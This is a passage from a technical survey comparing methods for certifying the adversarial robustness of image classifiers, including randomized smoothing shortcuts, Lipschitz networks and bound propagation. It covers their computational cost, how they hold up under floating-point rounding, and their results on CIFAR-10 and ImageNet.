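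Most of the one-time computation happens in step 1, which takes 50,000 × 10,000, or 500 million, forward passes for CIFAR-10. Ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies of each image would need the same number for 50,000 new images, so RRISE starts to save computation after roughly as many queries as there are training images. Park and colleagues report that this takes about 50,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 60,000 for FashionMNIST and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet. A camera recording 30 frames per second would produce 50,000 images in about 28 minutes.

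The advantage is smaller when the alternative already saves samples. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues put the break-even point at about 211,000 queries against the pilot-sample method and 181,000 against early stopping. They present these figures alongside the 1% settings, but they match the 5% settings. With the 1% settings, their formula gives about 85,000 and 69,000.

### RRISE at stricter failure levels

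In the main results, RRISE's certified accuracy at radius 0 is within 0.84 points of that of ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-10, for example, RRISE reaches 70.26% and ordinary smoothing reaches 70.88%. But this comparison allows both methods a total failure probability of 0.25, which is 250 times the usual $\alpha$ of 0.001.

RRISE's reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 33.91% at every failure level, including one with an offset of 0.76. With that offset, the corrected share can't exceed 24%, so RRISE can't certify any image at that level. The 33.91% is therefore probably ordinary accuracy, and the 0.84-point gap is weak evidence about certification.

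The offsets are more informative because they limit the certified radius. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, no image can have a certified radius above $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the offset. The table gives this limit for the published offsets.

| Dataset | σ | Failure 0.25 | Failure 0.10 | Failure 0.05 | Failure 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
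| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | none | none |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 | none |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies can certify radii up to 0.80 at $\alpha=0.001$. RRISE can't reach even the usual radius of 36/255 at a failure probability of 0.01. At that failure probability, it certifies about 65% of the images, and about 55% are both certified and correctly classified, but the average radius is only 0.05. It does better on FashionMNIST, where about 85% are certified and correctly classified, with an average radius of 0.14.

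The offset is large because the surrogate greatly overestimates the vote on a small share of images, and a stricter guarantee has to cover more of these images. Reducing the offset requires a more accurate surrogate rather than more calibration data.

RRISE's guarantee is marginal, so it no longer holds if the inputs stop resembling the calibration images. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring the inputs and recalibrating when they change.

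An earlier surrogate method, Accelerated Smoothing (Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2024), uses the predicted share as if it were the true one, without calibrating it. Its guarantee is only approximate, because overestimating the share makes the radius too large. When Park and colleagues calibrated a surrogate trained this way on CIFAR-100, it needed an offset of 0.98 even at a failure probability of 0.25.

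### Limiting the rate of false approvals

ProxC, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, also uses calibration, but it only decides whether to approve a prediction at one fixed radius instead of predicting the radius. It approves the prediction if the base classifier's score for the predicted class on a single noisy copy of the input is above a threshold.

To set the threshold, the operator runs the ordinary smoothing certificate on a calibration set of a few hundred unlabelled images. Only images that smoothing fails to certify can be falsely approved, so ProxC chooses the lowest threshold at which the approved images of this kind make up a small enough share of the whole set.

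The limit during calibration has to be stricter than the error rate $\alpha$ that the user wants, because an attacker can alter an image to make approval more likely. The smoothing theorem limits this effect, and the corrected limit is

$$\alpha_r=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\sigma=0.5$, $\alpha_r$ is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 1.6% at 0.25 and 0.41% at 0.5. Calibration needs at least $1/\alpha_r-1$ images, which is 62 at a radius of 0.25, 244 at 0.5 and about 1,200 at 0.75.

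In standalone mode, ProxC takes 51 forward passes, including the 50 for the label. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, it approved 56.11% of the images, and 48.53% were both approved and correctly classified. This is 7.6 points below smoothing with 2,000 passes. The gap widens at larger radii, and at 0.75 ProxC approved no images.

The one-time computation is far smaller than RRISE's. Running smoothing with 2,000 passes on each of 500 calibration images takes one million passes, and the standalone mode saves that many after about 510 queries.

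In fallback mode, the system runs the full smoothing certificate whenever the score is too low for approval, so the saving depends on how often this happens.

| Radius | Images needing the full certificate | Forward passes per image | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.2% | 523 | 3.8 times |
| 0.14 | 39.9% | 829 | 2.4 times |
| 0.25 | 50.9% | 1,042 | 1.9 times |
| 0.50 | 75.0% | 1,512 | 1.3 times |

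At a radius of 0.14, fallback mode approved 72.35% of the images, 2.29 percentage points more than smoothing alone. ProxC approved the extra images but smoothing could not certify them, so they have no proof of robustness, though some may be robust.

Fallback mode is hard to justify when early stopping is available. It keeps the marginal guarantee's weaknesses and gives a speedup of 1.3 to 3.8 times, whereas the betting method gives a pointwise guarantee and was 5 to 8 times as fast as standard smoothing. These speedups have different baselines, since the betting method replaced 100,000 copies and ProxC replaced 2,000. But early stopping needs the fewest copies when the task is a yes-or-no decision at a fixed radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues leave combining the two methods to future work.

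Heavier calibration improves the results at larger radii. With a vision transformer and 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, ProxC approved 49.8% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, up from 37.5%. It could then also approve 38.9% at a radius of 0.75. The number of passes per new image stayed the same.

### Where ProxC's errors fall

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the guarantee by attacking CIFAR-10 images. False approvals averaged less than 2% at every radius, against a limit of 5%. But the limit doesn't apply to the share of approvals that are false, and neither does $\alpha$ in ordinary smoothing.

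The error rate also varies by class. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.12, smoothing could not certify about 12% of the approved images of cats and deer, compared with 4% of those of ships. On ImageNet at the same radius, the false-approval rate was zero for the best 100 classes and 4.3% for the worst 100.

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold whose false-approval rate is above the limit for as long as the system uses it. The rate varies less from set to set when the sets are larger.

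If the original images change, the guarantee no longer holds until the operator recalibrates by running the smoothing certificate on a few hundred recent inputs, which don't need labels.

### Replacing the votes with a formula

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, needs neither a surrogate nor a calibration set. It estimates the effect of the noise from the network's behaviour at the clean image:

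1. Run the network once and compute how its last hidden layer responds to small changes in each input value.
2. Assume that this response stays linear across the full range of the noise, so that the class scores follow a normal distribution.
3. Approximate the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities. The formula for this step ignores correlations between the class scores.
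4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class comes first.
5. Apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to this count and compute the radius with the usual smoothing formula.

The bound in step 5 covers only the randomness of the draws in step 4, not the error from assuming linearity or from fitting the Dirichlet distribution. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the fitting error when the class scores vary little, but the limit contains an unspecified constant and assumes the normal distribution in step 2. The guarantee is therefore approximate, although they describe it as formal.

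Their own measurements suggest the error is large. With $\sigma=0.5$ and CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, their method gives a certified accuracy of 75.2% at a radius of 1.0, while ordinary smoothing gives 0%. A radius of 1.0 requires a vote of at least 97.7%. If three quarters of the images had votes that high, counting the votes of 100,000 noisy copies would have certified many of them. The formula must therefore greatly overestimate the votes, so its radii can't be valid for the smoothed classifier.

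The method is also less useful on a large GPU than its speedup suggests. It takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an A100, compared with 9.8 seconds for standard smoothing, but the same GPU could classify about 7,000 noisy copies in 0.7 seconds, which is enough for a real certificate at most useful radii.

The difference is much greater on small devices. With a small network, a Raspberry Pi 4 took 1.4 seconds per image instead of 691. In that time it could have classified only about 200 noisy copies, though a unanimous vote among them would still give a valid pointwise certificate with a radius of up to 1.8σ.

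The method uses no calibration set, so a change in the input distribution doesn't violate any calibration assumption. But the approximation error can vary between images, and the method can't detect when it grows.

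## Whether certificates survive floating-point arithmetic, and what soundness costs

The theorems behind all three approaches hold for exact real arithmetic, but networks and certifiers run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits. Most networks use 32-bit numbers (float32), where each operation can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 parts in 100 million. A sound method has to account for rounding both in the certifier's constants and bounds and in the network's scores.

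### How rounding breaks a valid bound

A function that adds 1,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 1,000,000 returns the input unchanged in exact arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But float32 numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the computed output is always a multiple of 0.0625. An input of 0.030 gives 0 and an input of 0.032 gives 0.0625, so the output changes by about 31 times as much as the input.

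Suppose a classifier's lead over a rival class is this output minus 0.04. At an input of 0.032, the computed lead is 0.0225, and so is the certified radius if the Lipschitz constant is 1. But at 0.030, only 0.002 away, the computed lead is −0.04 and the classifier predicts the rival class. The certificate is false even though the constant is correct. A larger constant wouldn't help, because the output jumps by 0.0625 however close the two inputs are.

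### Bounding the spectral norm from above

A Lipschitz certificate also fails if the stored constant is too small, which happens when power iteration stops before its estimate reaches the true spectral norm. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 1% too low, the product is 18% too low and every certified radius is 22% too large. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which power iteration had still not converged after 2,000 iterations. Power iteration converges most slowly when a layer's two largest singular values are nearly equal.

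Their alternative, Gram iteration, works on the whole matrix. Starting from $W_0=W$, each round computes $W_{k+1}=W_k^\top W_k$, which squares the spectral norm. After $t$ rounds, the method takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and undoes the squaring:

$$\|W\|_2\;\le\;\|W_t\|_F^{\,1/2^t}.$$

The Frobenius norm combines all the singular values, but each squaring increases the largest one's share. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the bound is 3.16 at the start, 3.009 after one round and 3.00006 after two. In exact arithmetic, the bound is valid after every round. In the test where power iteration needed more than 2,000 rounds, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 12.

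Each round takes more work than a round of power iteration, because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. For a layer with 3,072 inputs and 512 neurons, 12 rounds take about 2.3 billion multiplications, about the same as 725 rounds of power iteration. This assumes that the software works with $WW^\top$, which is smaller than $W^\top W$ here. The computation is done once per network.

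The Fourier transform splits a convolution into one matrix per frequency, and Delattre and colleagues run Gram iteration on these matrices in parallel. The resulting bound applies to convolutions that wrap around at the image's edges, whereas most convolutional networks pad the edges with zeros.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

A correct algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a Lipschitz certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier computes with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them to 16 decimal places after each round of Gram iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error. It also rounds every square root up.

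Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues released with their globally robust networks. The code added a small number to avoid dividing by zero, which made the Lipschitz constant too small for layers with tiny weights. On a digit network with rescaled weights, it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it certified. The code also certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. If the weights were small enough, rounding turned the constant into 0, so the code certified everything.

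These flaws barely affect networks trained in the normal way. On three such networks, certified accuracy was 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points lower with the verified certifier than with the older code. The flaws matter more when the network comes from someone else, who could exploit them to claim robustness the network doesn't have.

Computing the constants on a 2021 laptop took 17 minutes for an MNIST network, 20 minutes for a Fashion MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, whose inputs are about four times as large. Certifying each output then took about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing the data.

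The certifier's bigger limitation is that it handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, while Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1% for the best Lipschitz network certified with unverified code. Giving up modern architectures therefore lowers certified accuracy far more than switching to a sound computation of the constant does.

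### Certifying the network as it runs

The Dafny proof rules out rounding errors in the certifier but assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. A global Lipschitz constant usually underestimates robustness, which leaves some slack for the network's rounding errors. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, expected these errors to be very small in Lipschitz networks, since layers with small Lipschitz constants don't magnify them much.

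Murray tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using the three networks from the Dafny study. All three had false certificates, but only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, far too small to matter. A search through ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the usual radii.

The result changed when Murray gave the networks large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic, like the million in the example above. Biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the certificates hardly changed, but the rounding errors grew by a factor of about a million. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate. At a radius of 0.3, the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. On CIFAR-10 it refuted 370, or 7.9%. These are minimum counts, because the search can miss counterexamples.

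Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and makes a separate allowance for rounding. It certifies an input $x$ at radius $\epsilon$ if, for every rival class,

$$\hat m(x)\;>\;L\epsilon+E_x+E_{\text{ball}}.$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the computed lead over the rival, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the exact lead. $E_x$ bounds the rounding error in the lead at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it at every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. A perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ can lower the exact lead by at most $L\epsilon$, so it can lower the computed lead by at most $L\epsilon + E_x + E_{\text{ball}}$. In the example with the million, each rounding error can be as large as 0.031, so a lead of 0.0225 is not enough because it would have to exceed 0.0625 at any radius.

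The method computes these allowances layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most roughly its spectral norm, and adds new error in proportion to the size of its activations. Large biases produce large activations, so the check certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii. The check also confirms that no input within the ball can cause an overflow.

The worst-case allowances can be much larger than the real errors. A user who certifies a network before deployment can tighten the allowances by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic (float64) and measuring the rounding error and the sizes of the activations at each image. The table shows certified accuracy under each assumption, and the times on a laptop processor without and with these measurements.

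| Dataset and L2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Sound for float32 | Sound, with measurements | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 2.0 / 5.3 ms |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 3.8 / 9.0 ms |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 5.7 / 14.3 ms |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 3.5 / 8.0 ms |
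| EMNIST characters, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 7.7 / 16.4 ms |
| HIGGS particle-physics data, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 4.1 / 13.9 ms |

Without the measurements, the CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy, while the 62-class character network loses less than a point. The difference comes from the inputs rather than the size of the networks, which have the same hidden layers. Rounding errors grow with the input's L2 norm, while the allowance for the attacker, $L\epsilon$, grows with the radius. This norm is typically about 200 times the radius for CIFAR-10 images and about 35 times for the characters.

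The lost certificates may still have been true. The search found no counterexample to any of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's certificates at this radius, so most of the loss probably comes from worst-case allowances that are larger than necessary.

If the network runs in float64, the rounding allowances are so small that the method loses no certificates. This is the simplest fix, but float64 takes twice the memory of float32 and is much slower on many graphics cards. In float16, the method certifies nothing.

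Murray cut the one-time computation for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours with exact fractions to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in float64 and tracking its rounding error, but the user has to trust more unverified code. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but nobody has verified the Python program that applies it.

### Outward rounding in bound propagation

Complete verifiers are more vulnerable to rounding errors because they certify inputs right up to the decision boundary. Murray reviews several demonstrations. Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that complete verifiers can issue false certificates, using inputs almost exactly at the certified distance from the boundary. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks that a complete verifier declared robust despite their hidden triggers. Szász and colleagues (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer's numerical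 precision or the order in which it adds numbers.

The standard way to handle rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Rounding can then widen an interval but never exclude a value that belongs in it. The verifier has to widen its bounds further to cover rounding in the network itself. Murray says that α,β-CROWN and most other current verifiers do neither.

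ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, does both. Its GPU version uses linear bounds and normally certifies a network that runs in float64. It can also certify a float32 network by calculating in float32, but it then certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks in the table above. Murray therefore modified it to calculate in float64 while allowing for float32 rounding in the network. The modified version counts only part of that rounding, so its results look better than those of a fully sound version would.

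| Dataset | ERAN, exact network assumed | ERAN, float32 network | Time per input on an A10 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 92 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 204 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 172 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 142 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 547 ms |

On CIFAR-10, ERAN certifies more than the Lipschitz method if the network's arithmetic is exact, but far less once rounding errors are included. ERAN allows for rounding in every product it calculates, and these allowances build up as it substitutes the bounds back through the layers. The Lipschitz method applies its allowances only to the final margin. Even with measurements included, the Lipschitz method was at least 11 times as fast as ERAN, and it ran on a laptop processor instead of a GPU.

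The comparison favours the Lipschitz method in one way, because the networks' training rewarded Lipschitz certificates, and ERAN in another, because ERAN only had to certify an L-infinity box that fits inside each L2 ball. ERAN lost no certificates on float64 networks, so the losses come from float32 rather than from outward rounding itself.

Verifiers that are both complete and sound for floating-point execution have so far worked only on small problems. FMIPVerify, which uses integer programming, was tested on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels.

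### Noise that reveals the original image

In randomized smoothing, rounding causes a problem when the computer adds noise to the image. Later rounding, inside the base classifier, doesn't affect the certificate, because the theorem holds for any base classifier.

On a computer that keeps three significant digits, numbers near 0.823 are 0.001 apart. If a pixel value is 0.824, the noise must be near −0.823 to bring it close to zero, so the noisy value can be 0.001 or 0.002 but never 0.00123. If the original pixel is 0, the noisy value equals the noise and can be 0.00123. The noisy value therefore carries information about the original pixel, which a base classifier could detect.

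The smoothing theorem assumes that the noisy copies of two similar images overlap, so that votes at one image constrain votes at the other. Voráček and Hein show that this assumption can fail in float32. For most pixel values, they found another value at most two brightness levels away that could have produced the same noisy result less than 99% of the time. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image differ in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is below one in five million.

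They built classifiers that exploit this. For a single pixel value of 0.82, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is within that radius. They also proved that a classifier exists for which smoothing certifies all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images (500 from each of two groups of classes) at a radius of 3, even though each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to fake its results on a known test set.

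Their repair changes the sampling so that the guarantee holds in floating point. It needs only a source of fair coin flips and, for inputs whose values come from a fixed set of levels, such as images, runs about as fast as the standard procedure. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the sound certificates were very similar to the usual ones. Soundness therefore requires less extra computation for smoothing than for the other two approaches, at least for images.

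### What 16-bit training means for the stored constant

LipNeXt, the billion-parameter Lipschitz network from Hu and colleagues, trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which each rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. Low-precision training doesn't invalidate a certificate by itself, because the certificate depends only on the final weights and on how the trained network runs. But LipNeXt's certificate assumes that each weight matrix is exactly orthogonal, which would make its Lipschitz constant 1. Training restores orthogonality at the end of every epoch, but storing the result in low precision disturbs it again.

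Small errors can compound in a deep network. LipNeXt's ImageNet networks have 32 blocks with two orthogonal matrices each. If rounding raised the norm of each matrix by 0.2%, the product of the 64 norms would be 1.14 instead of 1, and the certified radii could be up to 14% too large. Hu and colleagues do not report how far the final matrices are from orthogonal or which precision they used for certification.

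The user can easily check the constant by running Gram iteration in float64 on the stored weights and tracking its rounding error, then divide every radius by the product of the resulting bounds. For the one-billion-parameter network, 12 rounds on all 64 matrices take about 53 trillion multiplications, or around five seconds on a GPU that sustains ten trillion per second.

The trained network is harder to certify when it runs in bfloat16. The worst-case rounding error of a sum grows with its number of terms, and each sum in this network has 4,096. Multiplying 4,096 by bfloat16's maximum relative rounding error of 0.4% per operation gives 16, and Murray's certifier rejects any network for which this product reaches 1. In float32 the product is 0.0002.

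A user who wants a sound certificate can therefore train in bfloat16 but should run the finished network in float32 or higher, which gives up some of the speed of 16-bit hardware. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in float32, which makes the actual error much smaller than the worst case for pure 16-bit arithmetic. Murray does not extend the method to such chips, leaving that for future work.

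## The three approaches measured side by side

Leino and colleagues timed all three approaches on CIFAR-10 in 2021, using a small network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. They compared GloRo, their own Lipschitz network, with randomized smoothing and two bound-propagation methods, BCP and the dual method of Wong and Kolter. The table shows the resources each method used to certify all 10,000 test images at a radius of 36/255.

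| Method | Whole test set | Time per image | Memory per image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (Lipschitz) | 0.4 s | 0.04 ms | 1.8 MB | 58.4% |
| BCP | 5.8 s | 0.58 ms | 19.1 MB | 51.3% |
| Wong and Kolter | 2,515.6 s (42 minutes) | 252 ms | 1,437.5 MB | 50.9% |
| Randomized smoothing | 36,845.5 s (10 hours) | 3.7 s | 19.8 MB | 64.2% |

GloRo's 0.04 ms is the time for one forward pass in a large batch. For each image, BCP takes as long as about 15 of these passes, Wong and Kolter's method 6,300, and smoothing 92,000. Smoothing's figure is close to the usual 100,000 noisy copies, so it spends nearly all its time classifying them. Wong and Kolter's method takes longer here than the 1,500 passes in the earlier worked example because convolutional layers have many more neurons, with 32,768 in the first layer alone.

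A 24 GB graphics card has enough memory for Wong and Kolter's method to process about 16 images at a time, or for GloRo to process about 13,000.

Smoothing had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but GloRo did better than smoothing on Tiny ImageNet (22.4% versus 16.9%) and on MNIST at a radius of 1.58 (62.8% versus 59.1%).

GloRo's seven-point lead over BCP on CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from its activation function. GloRo used MinMax, while BCP and Wong and Kolter's method are designed for ReLU. When Leino and colleagues trained GloRo with ReLU, its certified accuracy was 51.0%, about the same as BCP's. Certifying the whole test set still took only 0.2 seconds. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that Lipschitz certificates are fast to compute than that they are more accurate.

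The timings also cover only one small network on hardware that is now old, and Wong and Kolter's method ran on a Titan RTX while the others ran on an RTX 3080. The memory figures for the two bound-propagation methods include data used only in training, which Leino and colleagues kept in the measurement because GloRo's software could not leave it out.

The bound-propagation methods date from 2018 and 2020, so the comparison does not show how CROWN or branch and bound would perform. But the Lipschitz method was also faster in Murray's more recent tests, where it was at least 11 times as fast as ERAN, a verifier that uses linear bounds.

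### Training costs in the same study

| Training method | Time per epoch | Epochs | Total time | Memory per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 s | 115 | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 MB |
| GloRo | 6.9 s | 800 | 92 minutes | 3.6 MB |
| BCP | 47.5 s | 200 | 2.6 hours | 12.7 MB |
| Wong and Kolter | 516.8 s | 60 | 8.6 hours | 100.9 MB |

Training with GloRo takes 27 times as long as ordinary training, because each epoch takes about four times as long and GloRo needs seven times as many epochs. Leino and colleagues describe the computation required as comparable to that of ordinary training, which is roughly true of each epoch but not of the total.

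The comparison omits training time for smoothing, because adding noise to the training images takes almost no extra work. Choosing GloRo over smoothing therefore adds about 89 minutes of training but saves 3.7 seconds on each image certified. The time saved equals the extra training time after about 1,440 images, roughly a seventh of the CIFAR-10 test set.

The gap between GloRo and bound propagation widened on Tiny ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's. BCP used 715 MB of memory per training image and took about 23 hours to train, while GloRo used 10.4 MB and took nine hours. Wong and Kolter's method needed too much memory to train on this dataset.

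### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues compared smoothing with LiResNet, a Lipschitz network from 2023, on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. Smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 56.1% with 2,000 forward passes per image, while LiResNet reached 35.0% with one.

The two rows are not strictly comparable, as Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge. They ran smoothing on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but copied the 35.0% from the paper that introduced LiResNet. They tested smoothing on 2,048 images, so its result has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Smoothing also has a small failure probability, whereas the Lipschitz certificate is deterministic.

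The choice of noise, $\sigma=0.5$, may also understate what smoothing can do, because it suits larger radii. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, networks with $\sigma=0.25$ certified six percentage points more at a radius of 0.25 than those with $\sigma=0.5$.

The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt from Hu and colleagues has replaced LiResNet as the best Lipschitz network. It certifies 41.2%, which reduces the gap from 21 points to 15. Lipschitz-constrained transformers are much further behind, and the best one in the table, a small vision transformer called CertViT, certifies 21.7%.

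Most of the remaining gap comes from robustness rather than ordinary accuracy. LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly, and smoothing's certified accuracy at radius 0 is 60.0%. Raising the radius to 0.14 lowers smoothing's certified accuracy by four points and LipNeXt's by 16. At a radius of 0.75, more than five times larger, smoothing still certifies 41.1%, which matches LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 0.14.

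On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz networks do better at small radii. With generated training images, the largest LipNeXt certifies 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). Carlini and colleagues' diffusion-based smoothing reached 63.8% at the larger radius of 0.5.

Counting forward passes also exaggerates LipNeXt's computational advantage on ImageNet, because each of its passes takes much more computation. The network has 64 matrices of size 5,792 by 5,792 and applies all of them at every position of its image grid. If the grid is 14 by 14, a common size for vision networks, one pass takes about 420 billion multiplications, compared with about 4 billion for a ResNet-50. Under that assumption, smoothing with 2,000 ResNet-50 passes takes about 20 times as much computation as one LipNeXt pass.

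### Robust conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. It uses a calibration set to choose how large these sets must be to contain the true label at a given rate, such as at least 90% of the time. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs. Robust conformal prediction must keep the same rate when an attacker can change each input by up to $\epsilon$.

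Each label gets a score that is low when the label is plausible according to the network's output, and the set includes every label whose score is below a threshold. To make the set robust, the method must also include any label whose score an attacker could push below the threshold.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, do this with a stored constant. They pass each class output of a 1-Lipschitz network through a sigmoid with temperature $T$, so the score can change by at most $\epsilon/(4T)$. For example, with $T=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.03$, the method adds every label whose score is within 0.075 of the threshold. The method takes one forward pass.

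They compared their method with smoothing and CROWN on a single CIFAR-10 network with 10.7 million parameters, at $\epsilon=0.03$.

| Method | Running time | Average set size | Sets containing the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 10 s | 1.89 | 92.8% |
| Smoothing, 1,024 copies | 2,615 s | 2.30 | 94.6% |
| CROWN | out of memory | none | none |

The network was 1-Lipschitz by design, which favours the Lipschitz method, and Massena and colleagues didn't tune the noise level for smoothing. CROWN did run on a smaller CIFAR-10 network that they trained for it. In this task, CROWN can also be run before deployment to compute bounds for the calibration images and adjust the threshold once, so that new images need only an ordinary forward pass.

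On ImageNet, the Lipschitz method took 0.012 seconds per image and smoothing took 7.92 seconds, 660 times as long. Neither produced very useful sets. Smoothing's sets contained all 1,000 classes, and the Lipschitz method's sets contained 111 on average, even though $\epsilon$ was only 0.02, a seventh of the usual radius of 36/255.

The set sizes are weak evidence against smoothing, because its ImageNet network was not trained on noisy images. Smoothing also doesn't need 1,024 noisy copies of each image for this task, because the guarantee is an average and doesn't require a precise estimate for each image. Zargarbashi and colleagues based ProxC on their earlier method from *One sample is enough to make conformal prediction robust* (2025), which uses a single noisy copy at test time. The 660-fold gap is therefore specific to the smoothing method that Massena and colleagues tested.

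### Certifying every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel, so a 1,024-by-1,024 image has about a million predictions to certify. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained Lipschitz networks for this task on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Their method certifies an image of this size in less than 0.1 seconds. On an A100 GPU, they found it about 600 times as fast as smoothing, with comparable certificates.

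The network's margin gives each pixel its own certified radius, as in ordinary classification. But an attacker who wants to change many pixels has to divide the same perturbation budget among them. The Lipschitz constant limits how far the complete list of scores can move, and changing two pixels' predictions means moving two separate parts of that list. In the L2 norm, the squares of the radii add up, so the attacker can change a group of pixels only if

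$$r_1^2+r_2^2+\dots+r_n^2\le\epsilon^2.$$

To find the worst case, the method sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, until the total reaches $\epsilon^2$. Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The attacker could change any one of them alone, but at most three at once, because the three smallest squares add up to 0.14 and all four add up to 0.30, which is more than $\epsilon^2 = 0.25$. The sorting takes very little time compared with the forward pass.

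The bound is pessimistic because it allows for every shift in the scores within the limit, including shifts that no change to the image could cause.

Smoothing requires a full pass over a large image for every copy. Dividing the failure probability among a million pixels isn't the main source of computation, because going from $10^{-3}$ for one pixel to $10^{-9}$ for each of a million only triples the number of copies needed for a given radius when the vote is unanimous. SegCertify, an established smoothing method for segmentation, abstains on pixels whose votes are too close to certify. LocalizedLP, a later method with stronger certificates, used 153,600 copies and took 1,204 seconds (20 minutes) per image.

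Researchers have barely applied bound propagation to segmentation. According to Massena and colleagues, even the main verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

### A camera at 30 frames per second

A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms to process each frame. Suppose a network takes 1 ms to classify a single image, or 0.1 ms per image in batches large enough to keep the GPU busy. The next table applies these times to each method, assuming that the ratios Leino and colleagues measured for BCP and for Wong and Kolter's method also hold for this network.

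| Method | Forward passes per frame | One pass at a time | GPU fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz margin | 1 | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Intervals, plus the prediction | 3 | 3 ms | 1 to 3 ms |
| BCP | 15 | 15 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Smoothing, 333 copies | 333 | 333 ms | 33 ms |
| Smoothing, 2,000 copies | 2,000 | 2 s | 0.2 s |
| Wong and Kolter | 6,300 | 6.3 s | 0.63 s |
| Smoothing, 100,100 copies | 100,100 | 100 s | 10 s |

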